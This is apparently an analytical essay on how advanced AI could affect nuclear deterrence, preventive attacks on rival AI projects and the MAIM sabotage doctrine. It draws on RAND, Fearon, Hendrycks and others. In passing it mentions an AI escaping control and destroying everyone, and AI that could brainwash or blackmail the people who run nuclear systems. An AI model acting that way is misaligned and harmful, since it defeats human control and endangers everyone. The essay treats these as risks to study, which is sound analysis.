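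The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis undermines Geist's argument only if the argument depends on that hypothesis. A claim that a problem is intractable because it is NP-hard needs only the weaker assumption that P does not equal NP. The refutation leaves that question open, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

A method can refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) and still be too slow to use. One that took 2^√n steps would refute it, yet with 40,000 variables it would need 2^200 steps, far more than all the world's computers could ever perform. Anthropic's method is much less practical than that. According to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), it beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so the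 method can't be used to find submarines.

A better objection to Geist draws on *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post. It argues that complexity theory tells us almost nothing practical about the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit. Planning the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet software regularly finds the best route through thousands of them. Likewise, an attacker needs a good answer about one enemy on one day, not a method that works against every possible arsenal.

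But no amount of computing can supply information that the sensors never collected. If a dummy launcher and a real one produce the same readings, no algorithm can tell them apart, even if P equals NP. Geist also makes this argument. According to Karadeniz's review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist traces the limits of surveillance to the problem of reasoning under uncertainty, which adversaries exploit through movement and ambiguity. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains that he also expects AI to be good at deception, making it a "fog of war machine" that helps the side that is hiding. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a possible superweapon, since an attacker could also use the fog to hide its preparations. Geist's case is much stronger when it rests on deception than on complexity.

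### Cutting off the command

An attacker that could block the order to retaliate would not need to find the submarines first. American nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network, and also the hardest to assess. A shared flaw would be more useful to an attacker in hacking than in any other method, because the same software may run in many places.

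Fearon replies that the effect would be temporary. The weapons would still exist, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Some forces can also act without new orders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where a direct nuclear hit might not reach them.

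An attacker can't test its malware on the rival's real network, because the rival might notice and think a nuclear attack had begun. The attacker has to test on a copy, which can include only the parts of the network it knows about. Hacking might reliably do no more than delay the rival's response, and the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons during that delay.

To keep hackers out, Fearon recommended in 2025 stricter air gaps, which physically disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks. For systems that have to use radio, he suggested strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. Both parts of his advice should be reassessed because in 2026 AI systems became much better at hacking and found new weaknesses in cryptography.

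Operators can now be less confident in strong encryption. How much an attack discovered by AI would matter depends on the encryption's margin of safety. If an attack halved the effective length of a key, a 256-bit key would have the strength of a 128-bit one, and searching 2^128 possibilities would still be infeasible. A 128-bit key would drop to 64 bits, which a government could search. An operator that didn't know about the attack wouldn't know that its key was no longer secure.

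The printed codes are much safer. If they are truly random, at least as long as the message, secret, and never used twice, an intercepted message is equally consistent with every possible order of the same length, so even an infinitely powerful computer could only guess. The cryptographic results therefore undermine only half of Fearon's proposal. To defeat the printed codes, an attacker would have to steal the tables or corrupt somebody who handles them, and Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the system.

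Air gaps have worked fairly well, though never perfectly. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, goes too far in concluding that even an AGI would have no reliable way around them. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. But crossing an air gap usually takes a person or a piece of equipment in the right place, and an AI that finds software flaws faster does not automatically have either.

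Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible, but still thinks outright hacking of launch-on-warning systems, which let a country fire before enemy missiles land, is unlikely. Pimpale expects that flaws of the kind Anthropic's Mythos model can find would let an attacker confuse or delay these systems, or make their operators trust them less. Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws first, but some of their other precautions are dangerous. For example, a government that fears losing its communications may give junior officers authority to launch, which makes an accidental war more likely.

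### Shooting down the survivors

A missile shield that looks hopeless against a full attack could still be useful to a country that strikes first, because it would only have to stop the weapons that survived the strike. In the earlier example, the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 targets. If a shield stops 90% of the weapons launched in retaliation, each weapon has only a 0.1% chance of surviving the strike and getting through. The chance that none gets through is 74%, the same as if there were no shield and the strike had a 99.9% chance of destroying each target. A rival may therefore regard a shield as preparation for an attack.

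Missile shields are currently too expensive. Winter-Levy estimates that one that might stop North Korea's missiles would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and it would not stop Russia's. Pimpale argues that AI could change this. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses any spending contest. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win.

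That example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall in price would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add decoys for less.

Even the tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve in the next ten years, though it is possible. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research, 21–22% on administration, and the rest on production and launches. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they spend now. To reach a tenth, they would also have to make the hardware far more cheaply. Pimpale thinks they could, because much of the price of a specialised component covers design and testing.

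Fearon thinks a perfect shield is even less likely than a perfect first strike. The rival can use decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* also notes, citing a 1986 proof, that choosing which interceptors to fire at which targets is NP-complete in general. The objection to Geist applies here too, since the defender might not need the best possible choice. A harder problem is that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. A desperate state might also smuggle weapons into its enemy's territory before a war.

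A shield is also hard to build in secret. Rivals would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would have years to respond. But a state could improve the software it uses to analyse the intelligence it already collects without outsiders noticing. If the American lead over China is three to eight months, the software matters more, because that is too little time to build a shield or fill an ocean with sensors unless AI also makes construction far faster.

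The most likely danger is therefore a brief period in which one side can see more of the other's weapons than the other realises. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously and say that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusions. Even then, they expect military doctrine, bureaucracy and leaders' willingness to act to change more slowly than the technology. As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that any state can disarm Russia, China or the United States. Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of being disarmed could also be dangerous.

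### Winning below the nuclear level

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, a state with much better AI might hope to win any conflict short of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe subnuclear superweapons, including advanced drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure.

North Korea shows how much a nuclear arsenal limits the use of economic and conventional military advantages. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. In Fearon's view, a weaker nuclear state can always respond to a threat to its survival by raising the risk of nuclear war, even if its rival has more tanks or a faster-growing economy.

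Weisiger argues that decisive victory would be difficult even without nuclear weapons, because an intelligent enemy avoids being predictable. If a defender chooses between two positions by tossing a coin, even the cleverest attacker will guess right only half the time. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AGI might have recognised the German plan as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

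Superhuman speed has limits too. In Ukraine each side answers the other's drones with jamming and netting, and anything that works well quickly becomes a target. An army run by AI would lose equipment quickly, so its success would depend partly on how fast its factories could replace it. Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to help defenders on balance, because attackers have to leave cover to take ground. Cyberwar may also make both sides less willing to start complicated operations, since neither can be sure its own systems will work.

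Fearon allows for exceptions. He credits drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His largest concession is that one side might remove every intrusion from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, but he thinks it could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while.

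A state that defeats its rival's military may still not get what it wants. The United States defeated the armies of Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it preferred. Weisiger suspects that AI would make occupation harder because people would dismiss any message that suited the occupier as AI-generated propaganda.

Most of these arguments are about conquering and governing territory, but a pivotal act could have a much narrower goal. It might only require disabling a few dozen data centres and keeping them disabled. That would not involve crossing a border or winning over a hostile population, so most of the difficulties Weisiger describes would not arise. The target would keep its government, its army and all its missiles, and would have to decide whether its computers were worth the risk of a nuclear war.

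## Why a state that expects to fall behind might attack first

A government that fears a rival's pivotal act can attack the rival's AI project first, while the two sides are still roughly equal. Even a cautious, well-informed government with no particular ill will toward the rival might do this, and political scientists have a fairly precise account of when.

### Bargains that nobody can enforce

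War destroys lives and property, so in almost any dispute there is some settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries claim territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose lives and property worth 10 in the fighting. War is then worth 40 to each on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to agree on such a division.

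One reason is private information. Each government knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and has an incentive to exaggerate both. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft over a parade more than once so that foreign observers would overcount them. If both sides think they will probably win, they may find no settlement that satisfies both. AI probably makes this worse because a rival's progress is hard to observe.

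Fearon's other main reason is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight now, even though a binding deal would leave both better off. Fearon also considered prizes that can't be divided, such as a holy site, but thought them a less important cause of war because governments can add something else to the deal or draw lots. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), replied that drawing lots works only if the loser then hands over the prize, which is also a commitment problem. He also showed that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war even between governments that agree on all the facts.

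States keep treaties partly because other states can punish them for cheating, by cutting off trade or arming against them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from punishment, so no treaty it had signed beforehand would bind it. Its rivals might gladly let it build superintelligence if they could be sure that it would share the wealth and leave them alone. They can't be sure, which gives them a reason to attack whatever it intends. People who want their own country to win the race to superintelligence often give rivals this reason by arguing that the winner will be able to dominate everyone else.

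### When waiting is worse than war

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year. If they fight, the winner takes the whole benefit every year from then on. The rising state would win a war fought this year with probability p, and a war fought in any later year with probability p + Δ. Both states value a benefit that arrives a year from now at δ times the same benefit today, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − δ). A war causes a one-time loss of c_D to the declining state and c_R to the rising state.

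If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c_D.

If it waits, the best it can hope for this year is the whole benefit, 1. From next year the rising state will accept nothing less than it could get by fighting, which is (p + Δ)/(1 − δ) − c_R. The declining state gets what remains. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ × [(1 − p − Δ)/(1 − δ) + c_R].

Fighting is better than waiting when

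δΔ/(1 − δ) > p + c_D + δc_R.

The left side is what the declining state loses from the shift in power. The right side is everything available to compensate it, namely the rising state's share this year plus the losses both sides avoid by not fighting. The rising state can't offer more because it would have no reason to keep a larger promise.

The table shows what happens when δ is 0.9 and p is 0.5.

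| Shift in one year (Δ) | Loss to the declining state | War pays if c_D + 0.9c_R is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | Never pays |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

If the chance of winning a war shifts by 0.05, the declining state has no reason to attack, even if fighting would do it no harm, because the rising state can make up the loss of 0.45 out of its half of this year's benefit. If the chance shifts by 0.5, the rising state goes from an even chance of winning to certain victory, and no credible offer comes close to making up the declining state's loss.

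The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. If a rising state's chance of winning a war grows by 0.05 a year for nine years, it reaches 0.95, but in this model nobody attacks, because each year the rising state can compensate its rival for the next small step. If it gained the same 0.45 in one year, its rival would do better to attack as long as c_D + 0.9c_R was below 3.55. A slow arrival of AGI might therefore leave China and the United States as unequal as a fast one would, while giving both much less reason to attack.

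### What nuclear weapons do to the costs

In the formula, c_D is the declining state's cost of attacking now, so it depends on the nuclear weapons that the rising state has today. The rising state's cost, c_R, is for a war next year, so it depends on whether the declining state's weapons still work by then.

With δ at 0.9, everything in dispute is worth only 10. If the declining state would lose 100 in a nuclear war, no shift in power could make starting one worthwhile. But an attack on an AI project might not lead to nuclear war. Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, lists possible methods including cyberattacks on foreign data centres and military strikes on the computing and energy supplies that training needs.

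Suppose such a raid would freeze the balance of power, so that the declining state permanently kept half the benefit, a share worth 5. If it does nothing, it gets at most 1 this year and nothing afterwards. The raid is then worth the risk if the chance that it causes a nuclear war is below about 4%. A government that would never choose nuclear war could therefore still order a raid that might cause one.

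The rising state's cost of war, c_R, gives it a reason to keep making concessions. If c_R is 3 and the shift is 0.5, the declining state fights only if its own cost is below 1.3. If AI would let the rising state disarm its rival safely, c_R falls to zero and the limit on the declining state's cost rises to 4. A technology that might end nuclear deterrence next year therefore makes an attack more tempting this year, while deterrence still works. LawAI, a legal research institute, published an article arguing similarly that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, but that states will take large risks to preserve deterrence if AGI threatens it.

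### What the model leaves out

In the model, a war settles the dispute permanently, but a raid on data centres might only delay the rival. Keeping half the benefit for two more years is worth less than 0.9, which would justify less than a 1% risk of a nuclear war with a loss of 100. The model also assumes the total benefit is fixed. If AGI made the total ten times larger, a state whose share fell from 50% to 10% would have twice as much as before, provided the winner let it keep the 10%.

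Other omissions make the model too reassuring. The worst outcome for a state that waits is a share of zero, so the model cannot represent a government that expects conquest or the death of its population. If losing the race looked as bad as nuclear war, the threat of nuclear war would not be enough to deter an attack. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that leaders may also value national autonomy more than their citizens do, out of conviction or fear of seeming unpatriotic.

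Finally, both states in the model know p and Δ exactly. Real governments would have to guess Δ, and the decision depends mostly on it.

### RAND's estimate

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, takes the technology as given and examines the politics. It covers three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to a war over AGI. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

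RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The main finding is the same, but the comparison is now between "preventive attacks" rather than preventive wars. The change matters because a state that wrecks a data centre with malware has carried out a preventive attack whether or not a war follows, so there could be a good deal of sabotage even if war is unlikely.

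The framework's four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the later version, are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes extortionate demands that the rival might make once it is stronger. The formula above covers the shift and the costs, but assumes that an attack would work as well as any other war and that the rising state will exploit its strength. The last assumption matters a great deal, since Britain is much further behind the United States in AI than China is, and nobody expects Britain to bomb American data centres.

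According to the RAND analysis, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop it. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

The absolute probability came out low because the extreme case described in the RAND paper requires leaders to hold four beliefs at once: that the shift will be decisive and irreversible, that their enemies are committed to destroying them, that force can prevent the shift, and that they can use force without starting a general war. If each belief had an independent 30% chance, all four would coincide less than 1% of the time. They are not independent, since a leader who thinks AGI will be all-powerful may also be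 more inclined to think that the rival about to have it is committed to destroying them. But the last two beliefs are hard to hold together, because a raid small enough to avoid a general war may be too small to stop the project.

### Why the leader may be the more likely attacker

A state with a monopoly on AGI can be more likely to attack than a state whose rival is about to get one, because a leading state is still a declining state if it expects to lose its lead. Suppose a state with AGI has an 80% chance of winning a war, and that its chance will fall to 50% when its rival catches up. The rival is the rising state, so p is 0.2 and Δ is 0.3. The state with AGI does better by attacking now if c_D + 0.9c_R is below 2.5. Now take a state without AGI whose equally matched rival is about to get it, so that p is 0.5 and Δ is again 0.3. For this state the sum must be below 2.2, so it would attack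 over a narrower range of costs.

That difference is small, but the state with AGI would probably also expect to lose less in a war, because its AI could help it find targets, protect its own networks and conceal who was responsible. It would also know from experience what AGI can do, while the state without it would be risking war over a technology that might prove less powerful than expected. But a state that already has a large lead may feel secure enough to tolerate a rival that is catching up, particularly if that rival has nuclear weapons.

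Yudkowsky argues that one of the first few actors to have AGI has to carry out a pivotal act, stopping everybody else before they catch up. Whatever the motive, that is a preventive attack to preserve a monopoly. If the lagging state expects one, it has to weigh attacking now against the risk of being attacked itself, not just against a weaker position later. Its own attack on the leader, which would otherwise have been preventive, then starts to look pre-emptive.

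Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, are less worried. They expect the gap between the major powers to be too short for anyone to reshape the world in that time, and they think a state with a temporary lead would be too unsure how large or durable the lead was to try something dramatic. The present gap of three to eight months fits their view reasonably well, but it would fit less well if AI research sped up so much that the leader could achieve in three months what used to take years.

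Some of this planning has already started, with the United States as the state that falls behind. In the CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, Jacob Stokes considers what Washington might do if China were about to build AGI first, including infiltration, cyberattack and bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French site Developpez.com reports that he also calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. In practice, officials would probably weigh the risk of each option against the others. Even those who would never choose a war with China might choose the least risky item on a list of ways to avoid losing to it.

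### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the facts. The race will cause a war only if it makes some government more interested in using force and that government then decides that attacking is a good idea despite the likely response. Both steps depend on what that government expects. Even if Fearon is right that AI can't disarm a nuclear power, a government that thinks otherwise could still attack.

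Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders went to war with a much stronger country because they thought the alternative was worse. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel the same way. But he points out that governments with enemies usually don't attack them, and he sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. It may arrive sooner, but his argument depends little on the date.

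A series of RAND exercises provides some evidence that beliefs have this effect. Participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Their proposals would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, which might catch a mistake. However, participants in an exercise risk nothing, so they may be bolder than a real president would be.

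Beliefs can also reduce tensions. Weisiger thinks first-mover advantages in war are smaller than they look, and that governments would have less reason to race in secret if they agreed. But persuading them is difficult. Mueller notes that the US government is a minor voice on the subject compared with AI companies, which attract investors by predicting that AGI will transform everything. In 2026 those companies could also cite impressive results.

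This makes it hard for people who advise governments to decide how much to say about AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI might become or to say little and hope for the best. If the RAND analysis is right, a government that takes AGI seriously is more likely to attack over it. But leaders can be kept ignorant only until they find out, and Clark recognises that most people would think it crazy to try. A government that learned about AGI late would have to form its beliefs during a crisis, with less time to learn why an attack might fail.

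### What Beijing seems to believe

The Chinese government's view of AGI matters most because China is the nuclear power most likely to fall behind. Most specialists doubt that its leaders think AGI will decide the contest. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to reach AGI. Similarly, according to an article in *American Affairs*, the most influential Chinese view treats AI much like electricity. Another Chinese school hopes to reach AGI through robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, and doubts that larger language models will reach it.

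Spending supports the same conclusion. The four largest American cloud companies announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, while Chinese companies are spending less, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). Low spending is weaker evidence than policy statements, however, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues the opposite, that AGI has become a critical objective of Chinese state planning. Its evidence includes the government's 2017 AI plan, which already mentioned the mathematical models and theory of "general artificial intelligence". This shows that the state wants the research done, but not that Chinese leaders expect whoever gets AGI first to dominate everyone else, the belief that would make them consider an attack. CNAS tried four interpretations of China's approach and concluded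 that it is a messy mixture of all four and still taking shape.

If Beijing does see AI as something like electricity, an attack on American laboratories would make little sense. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to follow closely, let the Americans find the way to AGI, steal what it can and then put the technology to use faster than they do. Sabotage would destroy the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company, which would make an American success look less like a victory for the American state.

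These views could change quickly, and American discussion of preventive strikes may help to change them. On 4 September 2026, a week after the CNAS report came out, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) attacked it under a headline calling the idea utterly reckless. The article accused the think tank of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify striking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and of pushing technological competition towards a shooting war. Guancha is not the government, and its tone suggests it thought the Americans were exaggerating what AGI could do. But a reader in Beijing could also conclude that Washington considers AGI worth a war, and wonder whether the Americans know something about it that China does not.

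Chinese leaders could also come to fear that nobody will be able to control advanced AI. They would then have a reason to want an American project stopped even if they trusted Washington's intentions. They would also have a reason to limit their own projects in return, which they would not have if they feared only American dominance.

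## Threatening sabotage to deter a bid for dominance

A government that is ready to attack a rival's AI project can say so in advance, hoping to deter the rival and avoid having to attack. The scheme of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would make such threats mutual and predictable. It was proposed in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

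Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that David Abecassis quotes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). That threat would enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM could begin without one because each government would be acting to protect itself.

### Why rivals would not sit still

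Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a state that alone possessed superintelligence could overpower everyone else. They think a state would most likely gain this advantage through an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research and each generation builds the next. If a recursion made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

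Recursive self-improvement that succeeds leaves rivals at the mercy of whoever controls the resulting AI, while an AI that escapes control may destroy everyone, including those rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would wait to see which happens. A great power would also have the means to sabotage a rival's project, because frontier AI depends on a few very large data centres and a fragile supply of chips.

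Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument against what they call the monopoly strategy, in which one country races to superintelligence and then uses it to stay ahead for good. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues object that such a project would work only if rivals accepted permanent inferiority, or a risk of extinction, without trying to stop it. The data centres would be too large and hot to hide, so rivals would know where to strike. The objection also applies to a pivotal act by a single state, which would first have to build the system in view of the countries it meant to stop.

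### The ladder and the stabilising measures

The threatened steps form an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and covert sabotage, then rises through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the target several chances to stop and lets the attacker find out whether a mild step is enough before trying a harsher one.

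Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss this escalation ladder beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a low rung for the start of a war. They recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with many missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want inspectors to be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. A state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make it less dependent on spies.

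Their most unusual advice is to leave AI projects somewhat exposed to sabotage. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because such defences can look like preparation for an attack. Similarly, a state that buried its data centres and sealed its networks would seem to be preparing to race. If every state stayed exposed, governments could eventually agree to a slow, closely supervised recursion.

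### What MAIM borrows from nuclear deterrence, and what it reverses

Mutual assured destruction (MAD), which the name MAIM echoes, relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disables a threatening project before the project can harm it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call such sabotage pre-emption, though most of it would be preventive. The original paper caused some of the confusion with MAD, because its conclusion uses the phrase "retaliatory response".

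| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | Signs of a bid for dominance |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Disables the rival's project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| What must survive an attack | The weapons for retaliation | Nothing in particular |

The last two rows matter most for stability. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. MAD depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM needs both sides to be able to launch one, at least against AI projects. A state that finished its project before anyone stopped it could prevent the others from striking.

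But a race without sabotage may be worse. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a state that holds back does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway. Making the catastrophe ten times worse therefore gives neither state more reason to hold back. If a state could hold back and also stop its rival, a worse catastrophe would be a stronger reason to do both.

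### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat was not credible, and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". According to Mazarr's later summary of their case, neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

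Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are much easier to sabotage than this suggests. The most advanced work happens in data centres that their owners can't easily move underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would slow a project down, and a state racing to build advanced AI would be very reluctant to accept the delay.

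Events in 2026 support the view that great powers could disable each other's data centres. Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war, and the sites were still offline months later, in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). If Iran can do that, China or the United States certainly can. The attacks also weaken the claim in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that governments consider missile strikes on data centres unacceptable. But Iran was already at war, and the host countries have no nuclear weapons. Iran was trying to answer military force with economic pain, as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes, rather than to slow anyone's research.

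A government might not dare to sabotage a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of sabotage can itself be deterred by a bigger threat. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy to show that vague threats can work. They observe that nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though Washington never said exactly what it would do in response. But if a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may protect data centres too. Their own example suggests that China would hesitate to escalate, at least beyond sabotage it could deny.

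Critics charge that MAIM would make both sides quick to attack. Its defenders reply that poor intelligence, which AI Frontiers had raised as an objection, and the possibility of sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even without the doctrine. That is true, so critics can't blame MAIM for all the dangers of a race. However, a government that adopts the doctrine also has to develop malware, recruit agents and draw up strike plans. Its rival will notice some of this and may conclude that an attack is coming.

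### Losing the project either way

Rehman and colleagues also argued that sabotage would be a weak punishment. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Abecassis reached a similar conclusion using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an action fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the actor worse off even if the action succeeds. Sabotaging a project is denial, and it deters well only if the project is nearly certain to fail.

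Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 10 whether or not it succeeds, and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage always works, going ahead loses 10, so the state stops. If sabotage works 70% of the time, going ahead has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, so the state goes ahead. With these numbers, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time for the threat alone to deter the state.

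If the bid had a 70% chance of failing, the saboteur would have to add some punishment to deter it. A state that had won dominance could not be punished, so the extra harm could fall only in the 70% of cases where the bid failed, and it would have to be worth more than about 29. That would mean attacking things other than the project, which Abecassis considers much more dangerous than denial.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the threatened state has options other than racing or giving up. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to sabotage the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, but not slower ones. Suppose that, without interference, a recursion is worth 90 to the state and a slower method is worth 25. The state would choose the recursion. If sabotage works 70% of the time, the recursion is worth only 20, so the state chooses the slower method. The threat can therefore move a state to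 slower methods even if it is too weak to stop AI development.

This answers Rehman and colleagues if the threatened state believes its slower project will be safe from sabotage. If it expects sabotage either way, the 25 shrinks and the recursion looks better again. The promise not to attack the slower project is as important as the threat, and may be harder to make believable.

### Sabotage that half works, or that nobody can trace

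Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and find that MAIM meets none of them in the same way. Among other things, they question whether the sabotage would succeed and whether anyone could tell who was responsible. Engineers can restore a damaged training run from an earlier copy, companies can rebuild data centres, and a determined government could spread the work across many sites. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, usually considered a major success, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have.

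Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM shouldn't be judged by whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, because it doesn't rely on retaliation. They say it doesn't rely on attribution either, because sabotage damages a project just as much when nobody knows who did it.

The reply about attribution mostly works, but it conflicts with their expectation that, if talks fail, early sabotage will show the rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack doesn't show this very well, because the victim may blame the wrong country or mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. In either case, it learns little about whose line it crossed.

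The reply is weaker on reliability, because MAIM depends on prevention rather than retaliation, and prevention has to be more reliable. A few surviving missiles can be enough to deter a first strike. But if sabotage fails 5% of the time and the prize is world dominance, a government might accept those odds.

Critics may still undervalue delay. Suppose a project needs six months to finish, and sabotage destroys 70% of its chips. If the work slows in proportion, the project now needs twenty months. A country that trails by three to eight months could then catch up, removing the gap that made the project threatening. Sabotage only has to keep the gap small, which is easier than stopping the project. Delay is less useful to a country like Russia, which is too far behind to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals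 or stealing their models.

### A red line that moves too fast, or too gradually

A red line has to be one that a rival can see and can't get around. Hendrycks and colleagues draw theirs at a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated research. Abecassis argues that this is about as late as anyone could react. A recursion might run too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond, and it could be a very small step from acceptable uses of a system to using it as a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

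Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. If that proved wrong, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier red line. This is a fair answer on speed, though two months of warning would give governments far less time to act than two years.

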